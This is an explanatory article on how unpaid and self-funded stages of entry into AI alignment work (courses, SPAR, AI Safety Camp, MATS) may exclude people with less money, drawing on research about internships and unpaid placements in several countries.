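# Who is excluded when people must fund their own entry into AI alignment

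## How do people enter alignment work, and who pays?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes policy, security and the testing of new models, and most training programmes recruit for all of these together. Much of the work has moved from universities to AI companies and non-profits, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Newcomers therefore usually hope to become researchers or engineers at a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or at a non-profit such as Apollo Research or Redwood Research. Others look for work in policy or in running the organisations.

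The field is small, but it grew from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. There is no standard qualification for entering it. Newcomers become employable by gaining experience at entry points, which are courses, projects, fellowships, internships and periods of study. Some entry points pay well. Others are self-funded, meaning the participant pays, using savings, family money, a partner's income or wages from another job.

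### From free course to paid job

A common route into alignment work starts with a course from BlueDot Impact, a non-profit with a staff of seven that has taught AI safety since 2021, though people skip steps and take them out of order. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot's courses have reached more than 7,000 people and that nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in the field, though some would have done so anyway. Students pay no fee. BlueDot's autumn courses appear in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), which lists only programmes that are funded, cover costs or are free to the participant. Donors pay for the teaching, including Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Students take the courses online, so they have no travel and hardly any computing to pay for, but they do give up their evenings.

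Learners then study alone, entirely at their own expense. For example, SPAR's *Advice for applying* recommends that technical applicants strengthen their case by completing the ARENA curriculum and doing independent research, such as replicating a published paper, and that policy applicants gather writing samples. ARENA is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London for engineers moving into alignment. It pays for travel, visa expenses, accommodation and meals, and it also puts its whole curriculum online, as cleverhack notes. Someone can therefore study the same material at home after work, but without that funding. If the bootcamp runs at 40 hours a week, five weeks come to 200 hours, which would take someone with ten free hours a week twenty weeks.

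After that, many newcomers look for a mentor. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches them with working researchers for three months of remote, part-time research. The spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects at 5 to 20 hours a week, or 65 to 260 hours over thirteen weeks. It did not require research experience. In autumn 2025, Kairos, which runs SPAR, counted 309 mentees in 55 countries.

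In 2024 SPAR called itself a "volunteer research program". On an earlier, undated version of its website, it told mentees that they "aren't currently compensated" and that the organisers were exploring ways to fund them. SPAR now describes itself as a fellowship, but mentees still appear to be unpaid, judging by its published terms. Its 2026 site for applicants, *Research program for AI risks*, lists the benefits as mentorship, research experience, contacts, a good chance of co-authoring a paper, and prizes for the best posters and talks, which totalled $7,000 the year before. It doesn't list a stipend (money for a participant's living costs during a programme, usually paid without an employment contract). Projects can apply for up to $30,000 for research expenses such as computing, according to SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026*.

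AI Safety Camp runs online for about three months. Teams form around projects that the organisers have already chosen, and project leads must give at least ten hours a week. When the camp called for leads for its January to April 2026 round, it had no money for stipends and warned that any late grant could go only to participants in low-income countries.

A full-time fellowship is usually the first stage at which someone else pays the full cost. MATS is the best known. Under the winter 2027 terms in MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows work 40 hours a week for twelve weeks in Berkeley or London and receive a stipend of $1,600 a week. MATS also pays for travel, housing, weekday lunches and dinners, and computing of up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 on technical tracks. Foreign fellows also need the right immigration papers. MATS sponsors visas for Berkeley but not for London, and getting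 legal permission to work in a country is a separate obstacle at many employers.

MATS does not pay applicants while they wait for the programme to start. Applications for that round closed on 6 September 2026, offers went out in November, and the programme starts on 19 January. Someone who has left a job to study needs at least four and a half months of runway (the time a person can live without new income) to cover that wait, with no assurance of a place at the end. Selective full-time programmes accept roughly 3–10% of applicants and part-time remote ones closer to 20%, according to figures cleverhack takes from a May 2026 guide.

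MATS does not require earlier experience in AI safety. With odds like these, though, selectors need a selection signal, meaning anything in an application that they use to predict performance, such as a past project or a reference. SPAR advertises its projects as work that "serves as a strong signal for future opportunities", but how much that signal helps an applicant is an open question. If it helps a lot, people in practice have to complete an unpaid stage to reach the well-paid one, even though no rule requires it.

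Fellows who do well can stay on. MATS funds extensions of six or twelve months, with a stipend, housing and computing, and accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply. ERA, a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, offers its top fellows full-time funded positions of six months or more. Outside the programmes, a career transition grant can fund an individual to study, explore or work while moving into a field. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, had a personal grant in 2022 while he was still a doctoral student, and did MATS the year after. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, he recalls worrying about whether the move was financially responsible and whether he would have a stable career. Once he had a grant, "these concerns didn't seem like a big deal anymore". The grantmaker acknowledges choosing the people in the essay because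 they now do work worth admiring, which leaves out anyone who had the same worries, got no grant and did something else.

Kairos and Constellation, another organisation that trains newcomers, estimate that about 2,000 people will go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, 80,000 Hours reports. The field had "over a thousand" full-time workers in 2025, which is just over half as many if the true figure is close to a thousand. Not all of those fellows can get jobs in the field soon, and some will go through several rounds of applications. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg describes spending the last few months of 2026 applying for positions in AI safety, mostly without success.

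Senior people can enter the field through a paid route. In autumn 2026 Anthropic advertised a residency of six weeks to six months for professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers, at a rate equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year. The residency requires no background in machine learning and includes time for self-study. A physics professor can therefore earn a large salary while learning what a recent graduate learns at her own expense.

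### What "self-funded" covers

The clearest case of self-funding is someone who studies or volunteers full time while living on savings or family support. Unpaid work alongside a job or degree is probably far more common. SPAR presented its short hours as a way for people who work or study to build skills in their spare time. That is an advantage over a full-time unpaid internship, but it still requires having spare time.

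Reimbursement is a third arrangement. AI Safety Camp has earmarked some donations for "team reimbursements", which reach only people who can cover the expense first. ML4Good's bootcamps, which last about nine days, pose a similar problem because participants pay for their own travel, though tuition, room and meals are free and some help is available in cases of need. That help is a need test, a rule that gives money only to people who lack other means of taking part, or gives them more.

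Some stipends are too small to live on. When raising funds for its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp proposed three-month stipends of $1,500 for each project lead and $1,000 for each team member, so that young researchers would not need side jobs. In London, $1,000 would not cover three months' rent, though it might replace the income from a few weekend shifts.

Funders seem fairly ready to pay for computing. SPAR will support computing costs but does not pay its mentees. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's own service. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* gives doctoral students $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, and from this round no longer pays tuition or living stipends. Doctoral students may well have a salary from elsewhere, but free computing is of little use to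 a newcomer without one until someone covers their living costs.

Opportunity cost and cash constraints are separate obstacles that are easy to confuse. Opportunity cost is the pay or other benefit a person gives up to take part. An engineer on $120,000 a year who leaves for MATS forgoes about $27,700 over twelve weeks and receives $19,200 plus housing, so she loses little or nothing and can decide whether the move is worth it. A cash constraint is the inability to cover costs as they fall due, even when taking part would pay off later. A graduate with no savings may be certain that a bootcamp would make his career and still be unable to pay for travel there. A higher stipend helps the engineer, but the graduate may only need a small sum early on.

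People with caring duties, meaning regular responsibility for children or for ill, disabled or elderly relatives, can seldom leave home for weeks at short notice, whatever the pay. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* recounts how Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, went to California as a student for what he thought would be three days and stayed six weeks because a teaching post at a bootcamp came up. The post turned into an internship, and he took a semester off to do it. MATS considers requests to take part remotely case by case and names family obligations as a reason, but it cuts the hours to 20 a week only for exceptionally strong candidates.

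One freelance web designer combined several of these arrangements after deciding in late 2025 to move into AI safety as a generalist, the field's term for a specialist in something other than research or policy. The designer began by volunteering for two organisations, redesigning an events page for one and rebuilding the other's whole website. Commercial projects paid the bills, though the designer came to treat them as the side project. The designer also had two careers calls, took a short BlueDot course, attended a conference in London and made a new portfolio. By June 2026, after six months, the designer had promising leads but no contract. This is one person's experience, told midway, and a freelancer can reduce paid work gradually in a way that a nurse or a teacher cannot. The designer also reported hearing "whispers of exploitation" from others trying to enter the field. This is hearsay,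 but the worry is easy to understand when people care about a cause and need a record of unpaid work to be hired for it.

Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab began as an AI Safety Camp project, defends unpaid work in the camp's appeal. He argues that volunteers can get neglected ideas started, and that projects attract funders more easily once they have some results. The camp lists $1.4 million in later grants to projects that began there, but it does not list the projects that came to nothing or the people who could not afford to join one. Still, requiring pay from the start would have stopped some of this work, at least while donors' money was short.

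### Why it matters who drops out

People who worry about self-funded entry give two reasons, and they do not always point the same way. One is fairness to applicants. If two people are equally able and equally keen, and only one can afford six months of unpaid preparation, then socio-economic background has done part of the selecting. (The term means a person's class or wealth of origin, and researchers usually measure it by parents' occupation, education or income.)

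The other reason is that the field loses able researchers. 80,000 Hours argues that top performers in the field are considerably more productive than their peers, and that the best candidate for a post is often much better than the second best. If so, losing even a handful of people could matter a lot. The programmes turn away most of their applicants, so someone else may be ready to replace each person who drops out, and the loss is then only the difference between the two. That difference is small if the people near the top of the list are much alike. It is larger if 80,000 Hours is right, or if those who drop out would have brought different ideas to what Transformer describes as a "small, homogeneous community" whose research gathers around a few favoured topics. The complaint about fairness does not depend on what the excluded person would have discovered.

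Both arguments depend on how many people decide not to apply after looking at a programme's dates and working out the rent. This number is hard to get because programmes can count applicants, but nobody records those who don't apply.

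## How does an unpaid stage exclude people?

A newcomer will take part in an unpaid stage only if it is worth the opportunity cost and they can afford it.

### Two conditions

Taking part is worthwhile if

p × G > W + X − S

Here p is how much taking part raises someone's chance of a job in the field. G is how much more that job would be worth to them than what they would do otherwise, and it can include the value they place on the work itself. W is the pay they give up, X is any extra cost of taking part, such as travel, and S is the total stipend.

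Taking part is affordable only if, at every date t until a regular income resumes,

C + R(t) ≥ L(t) + K(t) + F(t)

C is cash in hand at the start, including whatever family will give or a bank will lend. R(t) is the total money received by date t, from a stipend or other work. The bills that have come due by then are living costs L, care costs K, and fixed costs F, such as flights and visa fees.

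Living costs belong only in the second condition. People pay for food and rent whether or not they join a programme. W already includes the wage they give up by joining, which would have covered these costs, so adding rent to W would count the same money twice. If the programme is in a more expensive city, though, the difference in rent is an extra cost and goes into X. Similarly, a parent who already pays for a nursery while she works has no new childcare expense, but one who needs a babysitter for an evening course does.

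As an invented example, suppose a woman takes home $2,500 a month and considers an unpaid three-month programme abroad. It would cost her $9,000, made up of $7,500 in lost pay and $1,500 for travel and a visa. If the programme raises her chance of an alignment job by ten percentage points, and she values that job at $100,000, her expected gain is $10,000, so going is narrowly worthwhile. But she would still need money for rent during the programme, and the expected gain doesn't provide it.

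It also treats a one-in-ten chance of $100,000 as equal to a certain $10,000. Someone with savings can lose that gamble and return to her old life, but someone without savings may end up in debt and would reasonably want better odds. Wealth therefore affects the first condition too.

In principle, a loan would solve the problem for anyone who meets the first condition but not the second. But training makes poor collateral because a lender cannot repossess what a borrower has learned, as the economists Lochner and Monge-Naranjo explain. Governments often lend to students on degree courses, but a newcomer working through a curriculum on their own is unlikely to qualify.

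### When the money arrives

In an illustrative three-month programme away from home, a participant spends $2,000 a month on living costs and $1,000 a month on care, plus $1,500 at the start for travel and a visa. Without a stipend, she needs $10,500. A stipend of $3,000 a month would cover all but $1,500 of this, but how much cash she needs at the start depends on when the payments arrive.

| Payment | Net cost | Cash needed at the start |
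|---|---|---|
| No stipend | $10,500 | $10,500 |
| $9,000 at the end of the programme | $1,500 | $10,500 |
| $3,000 at the end of each month | $1,500 | $4,500 |
| $3,000 at the start of each month | $1,500 | $1,500 |

If she is paid at the end of each month, she has to cover the travel and the whole first month, $4,500, before any money arrives. Each payment then covers the following month, and the last one arrives when the programme ends. In effect, she lends the organisers $3,000 for three months. If the first payment came two weeks late, she would need roughly another $1,500.

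American figures give an idea of how many people these sums would stop. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, asked adults about the largest emergency expense they could meet immediately from savings. Its *Savings and Investments* reports that 38% could cover at least $5,000, 50% at least $2,000 and 61% at least $1,000. So between 38% and 50% could find $4,500, and between 50% and 61% could find $1,500. Paying in advance would therefore bring the programme within reach of up to another 23% of adults, at hardly any cost to the funder. This is only a rough guide, because applicants to alignment programmes are not typical American adults and few people would spend all their savings on a fellowship.

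For the unpaid version, people need savings that come closer to covering all their expenses. In the same survey, 55% of adults had set aside enough for three months' expenses, compared with 37% of people aged 18 to 29 and 21% of those with a family income under $25,000. Three adults in ten could not have covered three months' expenses even by borrowing or selling things.

Whether someone can afford an unpaid stage depends on their expenses as well as their savings, and expenses vary widely. During a three-month, full-time, unpaid online programme, a student who lives with her parents and spends $400 a month on food, transport and a phone needs $1,200. The Federal Reserve's *Living Arrangements and Care Work* reports median monthly costs of $1,083 for paid childcare and $1,900 for housing among families who pay for both. Adding medians gives only a rough estimate, but a parent with these two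 bills would need almost $9,000 for the three months, before food. A stipend of $1,000 a month would more than cover the student's expenses but leave the parent nearly $2,000 short every month. If the parent has a partner, the partner's wage might cover that gap.

The student's position is common. In 2025, 49% of American adults under 30 lived with a parent. Some of them contribute to the household, so living with a parent isn't always a sign of comfort, and it helps less if the programme is in another city. But a relative's spare room saves a newcomer thousands of dollars, and application forms don't record it. Parents also depend on relatives. A quarter of those with children under 13 had paid for childcare in the week before they were surveyed, while 44% had used unpaid care, most often from grandparents. A parent who moves to Berkeley for twelve weeks may have to pay full price to replace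 that help.

### Four ways to lose someone

People who fail either condition may not apply, may decline an offer, or may drop out partway. Others stay but produce weaker work while also holding a job. There is evidence of all these outcomes from internships in the United States and from the compulsory unpaid placements of Australian students in health, teaching and social work. Neither is much like an alignment research project, but the people doing them have similar household budgets.

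A 2023 survey of 5,355 US students offers some evidence about people who don't apply. In the survey, 27% had done an internship, and more than half of the rest had wanted one. *Navigating Barriers to Access Internships* (Song and Hora, 2024) examined about 2,100 students who had wanted an internship but not had one, including some who had applied unsuccessfully. Students could name up to nine obstacles. At four-year colleges, first-generation students, whose parents had not attended college, had 48% higher odds than others of naming insufficient pay.

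One of the results points the other way. At two-year colleges, students from lower- and working-class homes had odds about 38% *lower* than middle-class students of blaming insufficient pay, once the model accounted for their parents' education and other characteristics. They were more likely to say they did not know how to find an internship. Perhaps pay really was a smaller problem for them. Or perhaps people who never find an opening never learn what it pays, in which case surveys like this understate the effect of money on those furthest away. The data fit both readings. (How far richer graduates are more likely to work unpaid is a separate question, with better data.)

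Keeping a job can matter more than the pay on offer. *Students Reveal Obstacles Preventing Them From Taking Internships* reports a 2024 survey by NACE, an American association of careers staff and recruiters. In the survey, 38.9% of students said they had to stay at their current job, while 24.3% said the internship was unpaid. A three-month stipend replaces three months' wages but doesn't ensure that someone can return to her old job.

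This is also why established professionals decline offers. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a post from August 2026, argues that fellowships fail mid-career professionals because these people must resign, take a large pay cut and spend three months on something that doesn't guarantee a job. Many of them could afford this, but the first condition fails for them because W is large and p is uncertain. A commenter who is otherwise sceptical of the post concedes that family obligations would stop some people, however dedicated they were.

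For younger people, the second condition may be the one that fails. The University of Wisconsin–Madison quotes Janelle, a 26-year-old student who was about to marry: "not getting paid for several months is just not something I can afford". In the same research, a third of the students who could not take an internship gave lack of pay as a reason.

People drop out because the second condition has to hold at every date, and a budget that works on the first day can fail in week seven. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the same 2025 survey, 59% of adults had faced at least one major unexpected expense in the previous year, most often a car repair. In Australia, social work students must complete about a thousand hours of unpaid placement. The Australian Council of Heads of Social Work Education (2023) told the government that poverty was leading some to postpone placements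 and others to leave their degrees. Research commissioned by the council found that one in five undergraduates were withdrawing because of financial stress, the news agency AAP reported in *Students face poverty from course they 'do for love'*.

One in five probably overstates the effect of placements alone, because the council was asking for money and "financial stress" covers more than placements. A students' campaign survey cited by Rural Health West found that 49% of health students had considered leaving their degree over placement pressures, though many who consider leaving may not do so. However, these students have a strong reason to stay, because they lose a qualification if they leave. A volunteer on an alignment project has no degree at stake and may leave sooner.

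Postponing is a milder outcome, but the delay can be long. At $500 a month, saving the $10,500 in the example would take 21 months, and by then the programme may have changed or closed.

### Weaker work beside a job

Many people respond to an unpaid stage by keeping a job and fitting the project around it. HR Brew (2025) reported that first-generation students in the US are more likely than others to do a separate job or take courses alongside an internship. Someone who works on a project after a shift may be more tired and have less time for it than someone who can spend forty hours a week on the same project.

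*Financial implications of unpaid clinical placements* (Beks, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) reviews 33 Australian studies in which this pattern appears repeatedly. In an interview study, student nurses with families described working extra paid hours in the weeks before and after a placement, and some reported lower grades. In a survey of 2,320 social work students, 47% of the mature-aged respondents said paid work left them overtired, and the same share had lower grades than they expected. All but one of the studies were descriptive, though, so they cannot show how much better these students would have done with more money.

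Money also affects which work people choose. For *Placement poverty has major implications for the future health and education workforce* (2024), Lambert, Austin and colleagues surveyed 530 students in Australia and New Zealand. Almost 64% said that cost, rather than what they would learn, always or sometimes decided which placements they preferred. A newcomer to alignment might similarly choose the project with the shortest hours over the one with the best mentor.

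*Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?* (Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect, though from a very different workplace. It reports a field experiment in which 408 low-income men in rural Odisha, India, spent two weeks making disposable plates from leaves, all for the same fixed amount per plate. Some received all their pay on the last day. The others received what they had earned so far four days before the last day, and the rest on the last day.

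The men who were paid early immediately repaid loans and bought household goods. From the next day they made about 7% more plates than the others, and the gain was concentrated among the poorest. They also seem to have made fewer mistakes, though this was clearer among the poorer workers than in the whole group. Output rose only once the men had the cash, not when the payment dates were announced. A higher rate per plate made workers faster but no more careful, which suggests that early payment did more than motivate them. Kaur and colleagues think the men paid early were less distracted by worry.

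The experiment is weak evidence that a graduate debugging code in London would produce 7% more. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), whom Kaur and colleagues cite, found no difference in how low-income Americans thought or made decisions before and after payday. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that being paid in arrears harms the work of people who manage to stay, as well as keeping others out.

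Weaker work also reduces p, because selectors for the next stage judge applicants by the project they finished at the unpaid one. They reject thin research, perhaps fairly on the evidence they have. The programme records an ordinary rejection, so even a perfect count of the people who never applied would miss this applicant.

### Money, networks, credentials and language

In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many people in AI safety use, Aleksei Khvostov argues that money is one of several interlocking obstacles for some newcomers. Khvostov came to AI safety in mid-career, after fifteen years of editorial work in Russian-language media, and now lives in the United States. The post is about people like Khvostov, who are experienced, come from outside the English-speaking world, and often have dependants or immigration constraints.

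Money is a barrier for this group because they have to study and volunteer alongside paid work. Credentials are another, since selectors may discount a foreign degree or fail to recognise a senior post elsewhere. Networks matter because feedback, introductions and invitations pass between people who already know each other, often at conferences in the US or UK, and people watching a livestream miss the conversations between talks. The language barrier includes style of argument as well as grammar. People in the field prefer writers to state their uncertainty and spell out their assumptions, and Khvostov suggests that readers may mistake someone trained in another style for a poor thinker.

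Some of these barriers are harder to remove than others. People can improve their credentials by themselves, since a good portfolio can partly make up for an unfamiliar CV. Khvostov thinks networks are the hardest barrier, because nobody can introduce themselves to a circle they don't know exists. A programme that removes only one barrier will still miss people stopped by the others. The post's remedies, which include paid trial tasks, follow from this.

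On this account, how much a stipend achieves depends on how much the barriers affect the same people. If newcomers must get past all four, and each stops half of them independently of the rest, one in sixteen gets in. A stipend that removes the money barrier doubles this to two in sixteen, but the other fourteen are still excluded. If instead the same half of newcomers face all four barriers, the stipend lets in nobody new, because everyone who lacks money also lacks contacts, credentials and fluency.

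Both versions rest on the assumption that money does nothing to lower the other barriers, which seems too pessimistic. Building a portfolio takes months of free time, which a stipend can fund. A stipend can also pay for a conference ticket or for someone to edit an application. Money might therefore lower two or three barriers at once, though probably not the network barrier if, as Khvostov says, contacts depend on being near people who already work in the field.

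The post is based on one person's experience, as its author acknowledges while asking for examples of programmes that already handle the problem well. It can help a programme's staff identify barriers they might overlook, but it doesn't show how many people face all four. Song and Hora's internship research doesn't show this either. They found that obstacles such as transport, pay and course load affect the same groups of students, but their comparisons don't show how often one student faced several together. They suggest future research on the links between the nine barriers.

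## Are graduates from richer families more likely to work unpaid?

In Britain, graduates from richer families are slightly more likely to work unpaid. The gap is small because family background has two opposing effects. Poorer graduates are less likely to do an internship of any kind, but those who do one may be more likely than richer interns to be unpaid.

The share of a group that has interned unpaid equals the share that has interned at all multiplied by the share of those interns who were unpaid. Exclusion from internships lowers the share of poorer graduates who intern, while sorting into unpaid internships raises the share of those interns who are unpaid. Suppose 60% of rich graduates intern, half of them unpaid, while 30% of poor graduates intern, all of them unpaid. Then 30% of each group has worked unpaid, even though the poor graduates were half as likely to intern and none of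 their internships paid. Someone who looked only at the 30% figure would conclude that money made no difference.

### Unpaid work six months after a degree

The biggest source of evidence is a British survey called the Destination of Leavers from Higher Education. It asked each year's graduates what they were doing on one day in January, about six months after they left university, and about 80% replied. Among British citizens who finished science degrees between 2003 and 2012, 7,340 were in unpaid work on that day and 267,680 were in paid work. Among those with a known family background and degree class, 57.7% of the unpaid workers came from higher-status families, against 54.0% of the paid workers. Higher status means that the graduate's parents had professional or managerial jobs. (For students who started after the age of 21, it refers to their own earlier job.)

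About 3.2% of the higher-status graduates who were working had an unpaid post, compared with 2.7% of the rest. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this large, but it is less than half a percentage point.

Sex made more difference than class to whether graduates worked unpaid. Women made up 58.0% of unpaid workers and 48.8% of paid ones, so about 3.2% of working women were unpaid, compared with 2.2% of working men. About 66% of unpaid workers had a first or upper second-class degree, compared with 61% of paid workers. Women who had good degrees and came from higher-status families were especially common among the unpaid.

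*Access to and Returns from Unpaid Graduate Internships* (Holford, 2017) uses the same survey to study English and Welsh graduates in all subjects, so the two sets of figures overlap. Because the survey did not ask about internships, Holford counted unpaid posts in professional, technical and office occupations, leaving out teaching and medical placements and most volunteering. Of the 8,661 interns identified from the classes of 2005 to 2011, 53.5% had parents in professional or managerial jobs, compared with 47.3% of graduates in paid work. The gap is wider than among the scientists, perhaps because the narrower definition excludes people who were volunteering while they looked for a job.

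Some of this gap arose because interns more often came from elite universities and had better degrees. Even after Holford allowed for university, degree class, subject, ethnicity and several other characteristics, having professional or managerial parents raised the odds of being an unpaid intern instead of a paid worker by about a fifth, and private schooling raised them by about a third.

However, some disadvantaged groups were also more likely to work unpaid. Black graduates made up 4.2% of the unpaid interns and 2.1% of the paid workers, and 12.2% of the interns had a disability, compared with 8.4% of the paid workers. Holford suggests that some of these graduates took unpaid internships because they could not get paid jobs. If so, unpaid posts attract both people who can afford to wait for the career they want and people who can't find paid work. An organisation therefore can't conclude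 that its unpaid stage is open to everyone just because many of its volunteers are minority graduates.

### Exclusion and sorting

Only about 1% of the graduates Holford studied were unpaid interns on the January day. That count misses anyone who interned as a student, or who started in July and finished by Christmas. In December 2024, the Sutton Trust, a British social mobility charity, commissioned a poll of 1,232 graduates aged 21 to 29 to find out how many had ever interned. *Unpaid and underpaid internships* (Holt-White and Cullinane, 2025) reports the results. In the table, "underpaid" means below the legal minimum wage, and the last two rows are calculated from the first two.

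| | Middle-class graduates | Working-class graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Had done an internship | 55% | 36% |
| Had done an unpaid or underpaid one | 37% | 28% |
| Had interned, but never unpaid or underpaid | 18% | 8% |
| Share of interns who had done an unpaid or underpaid one | 67% | 78% |

Working-class graduates were less likely than middle-class graduates to have done an unpaid or underpaid internship, but only because they were much less likely to have interned at all. Those who had interned were more likely to have done so for little or no pay. If working-class graduates had interned as often as middle-class graduates, and the share of their interns who were unpaid or underpaid had stayed the same, about 43% of them would have done such an internship, compared with 37% of middle-class graduates.

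Holt-White and Cullinane conclude that middle-class interns gained most from the growth in paid posts since the charity's previous survey in 2018. The share of internships paying at least the minimum wage rose from 27% to 37% in 2024. Over the same period, the share of middle-class graduates who had interned without ever being unpaid or underpaid rose from 14% to 18%, while the share among working-class graduates stayed at 8%.

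The exact size of the sorting gap is uncertain because only 623 people in the poll had interned, and fewer still were working-class. Middle-class graduates were twice as likely to have done more than one internship, which gave them more chances to have a bad one, so comparing individual internships rather than graduates would probably show a somewhat larger gap.

### Money, contacts and choice of degree

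Among working-class graduates in the poll who had not interned, 26% said they could not afford to, compared with 15% of middle-class graduates who had not interned. That is about 17% of all working-class graduates and 7% of all middle-class graduates. If all these people had interned, the class gap in internship rates would have shrunk from 19 percentage points to about 9. This is a generous estimate of the effect of money alone, since people could give several reasons for not interning and some would not have found a post anyway. The two groups were about equally likely to say that they did not want or did not need an internship.

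Those who did work without pay, or for expenses only, mostly had help. Parents gave money to 40% of them, 39% lived rent-free with family or friends, and 27% had a paid job on the side. Working-class interns relied more on a second job. The cash constraint also affects middle-class graduates. When asked whether they could have taken an unpaid internship in their dream job after university, 41% of working-class graduates and 32% of middle-class graduates said no.

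Contacts look more important than money in this poll. Only 11% of internships came through an open advertisement, and 20% came through a relative or friend who knew someone at the organisation. Half of the working-class graduates who knew a professional through their family or neighbourhood had interned, compared with 21% of working-class graduates and 40% of middle-class graduates without such a contact. Among graduates with a contact, the class gap in unpaid or underpaid internships nearly disappears, at 41% for the working class and 43% for the middle class.

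Working-class families that know a lawyer or a doctor may differ from those that don't in many other ways, such as how much they know about careers or where they live, so these figures don't isolate the effect of contacts.

*Inequality in Internships* (2025), work in progress by researchers at the London School of Economics, deals with this problem by comparing siblings in Dutch administrative records. One of its analyses has more than 650,000 observations. Students with parents in the top 1% of incomes were 38% more likely to do an internship during their degree than students with parents in the bottom 1%. The records do not separate paid internships from unpaid ones, so the study measures who does an internship but cannot show whether richer students are more likely to work unpaid.

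The researchers identified the industries in which students of each subject usually intern, and counted a student as connected if a relative worked in one of them. Siblings who study different subjects, or study at different times, often differ in whether they are connected. Comparing siblings therefore removes the effect of whatever they share, including their parents' wealth and attitudes. The comparison also adjusts for each student's subject, university and year.

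A connection made no difference to bachelor's students' chances of an internship. It raised master's students' chances by 1.1 percentage points, or about 5%, and by 10–15% in some subjects. In a simulation that gave every student a connection, the gap between rich and poor students shrank by 9%. This is much less than one would expect from the British poll, although the poll defined contacts differently and covered another country. The sibling comparison is the best evidence of cause in any of these studies of access, but it isn't perfect, since someone who follows a parent into an industry may be keener on it than a sibling who doesn't.

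Choice of degree explained more of the gap, which was 23% smaller when students were compared with others on the same university programme. This may be partly because richer students happen to like subjects where internships are common, and partly because they get better advice at school about which programmes lead to jobs. Scores in the national school-leaving exams explained none of the gap, which counts against the idea that richer students intern more because they are more able.

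Programme and connections together explain at most about a third of the gap. Money may explain some of the rest. Dutch students from poorer families were much more likely to have jobs in places such as shops and restaurants, which they might have to give up for an internship, while richer students were a little more likely to have jobs related to their studies. The researchers call this evidence only indicative and plan to test it properly.

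### An American study that found no sorting by income

Jang-Tucci, Hora and Zhang studied interns at 13 American colleges between 2018 and 2020 and found that the share who were unpaid barely differed by family income. In the fuller version of their results, *Gatekeeping at work* (Hora, Jang-Tucci and Zhang, 2022), 43.7% of interns from families with less than $100,000 a year were unpaid, against 42.1% of interns from richer families. The difference was well within chance, and remained so after they allowed for subject, type of employer and other characteristics. The journal version, also titled *Gatekeeping at work* (Jang-Tucci, Hora and Zhang, 2025), has the same main finding, that students' personal characteristics did not by themselves predict pay.

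This comparison includes only people who had an internship, so it does not rule out that unpaid internships favour the rich. About 70% of the students who answered the survey had not done any internship, and if poverty kept some of them out, a comparison among interns would not show it.

This conflicts with the British evidence on sorting, for several possible reasons. A single cut-off at $100,000 puts a family living in poverty in the same group as one earning $95,000. The colleges also volunteered for the study, and six of the 13 were historically Black institutions, so the sample is far from typical of American students. Earlier American results vary too. Hora and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Gardner in which 46% of interns from families earning below $80,000 were unpaid, compared with 40% of those from richer families. Gardner had expected the opposite, reasoning that poorer students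 could not afford to work for nothing.

The kind of work did predict pay in the American study. About one in five interns studying business, science or engineering went unpaid, compared with 81% of those preparing for social service professions. Non-profits left 61% of their interns unpaid, government bodies 44% and companies 25%. After adjustment for field of study, non-profits were still about 24 percentage points less likely to pay than companies. This is relevant to alignment because non-profits run many of the entry points into the field, though the best-known fellowships pay well.

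Subject also seems to largely explain the difference between men and women, because women more often studied subjects in which most interns were unpaid. In the raw figures, 47% of female interns and 33% of male interns were unpaid, but the gap was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for subject. Whether this makes the result fairer is debatable, since women in those subjects still have to cover their rent while working unpaid.

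### What unpaid work leads to

The British data show little sign that unpaid work leads to a better job on average, though many graduates accept it for that reason. Three and a half years after graduating, science graduates who started in unpaid work earned 22.5% less than those who started in paid work, after adjustment for degree class, sex, family background, ethnicity and year of graduation. They were also 5.1 percentage points less likely to be working in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, although that gap could be due to chance.

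Graduates who had found unpaid work through personal contacts appeared to be an exception. They were almost exactly as likely to be working in science later as graduates who had found paid work by other means, though they still had the earnings loss of about 25%. Higher-status graduates were slightly more likely to find work through contacts, so unpaid work could help them more than it helps others. But only about 80 people in the follow-up had found unpaid work through contacts, and their 9.1-percentage-point advantage over other unpaid workers was not statistically significant.

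Someone set on a particular field may have to choose between unpaid work inside it and paid work outside it, as when a newcomer to alignment weighs an unpaid research project against a paid job in advertising. Graduates who started in an unpaid science post were 29 percentage points more likely to be in science later than those who started in a paid job elsewhere. But that figure is based on roughly 50 people in unpaid science posts, and those who work unpaid to stay in science are probably the most determined to stay. Paid science jobs had a much stronger association with staying, at about 52 points.

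To get closer to cause and effect, Holford matched each unpaid intern with a paid worker who had similar characteristics and, in a further check, with one who had given the same reasons for taking the post. Three years later, the interns earned about £3,500 a year less than the paid workers and £1,500 to £1,800 less than graduates who had gone on to further study. The only clear benefit was that the interns were more satisfied with their careers than people who had been unemployed, travelling or otherwise out of work.

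Matching can remove only differences that the survey recorded. For example, a graduate who took an unpaid post after many rejections would probably have earned less than average anyway, but the survey didn't ask about rejections. The earnings loss may also be temporary. Holford cites German research by Harms in which former interns initially earned 20–40% less than similar graduates but caught up within five years.

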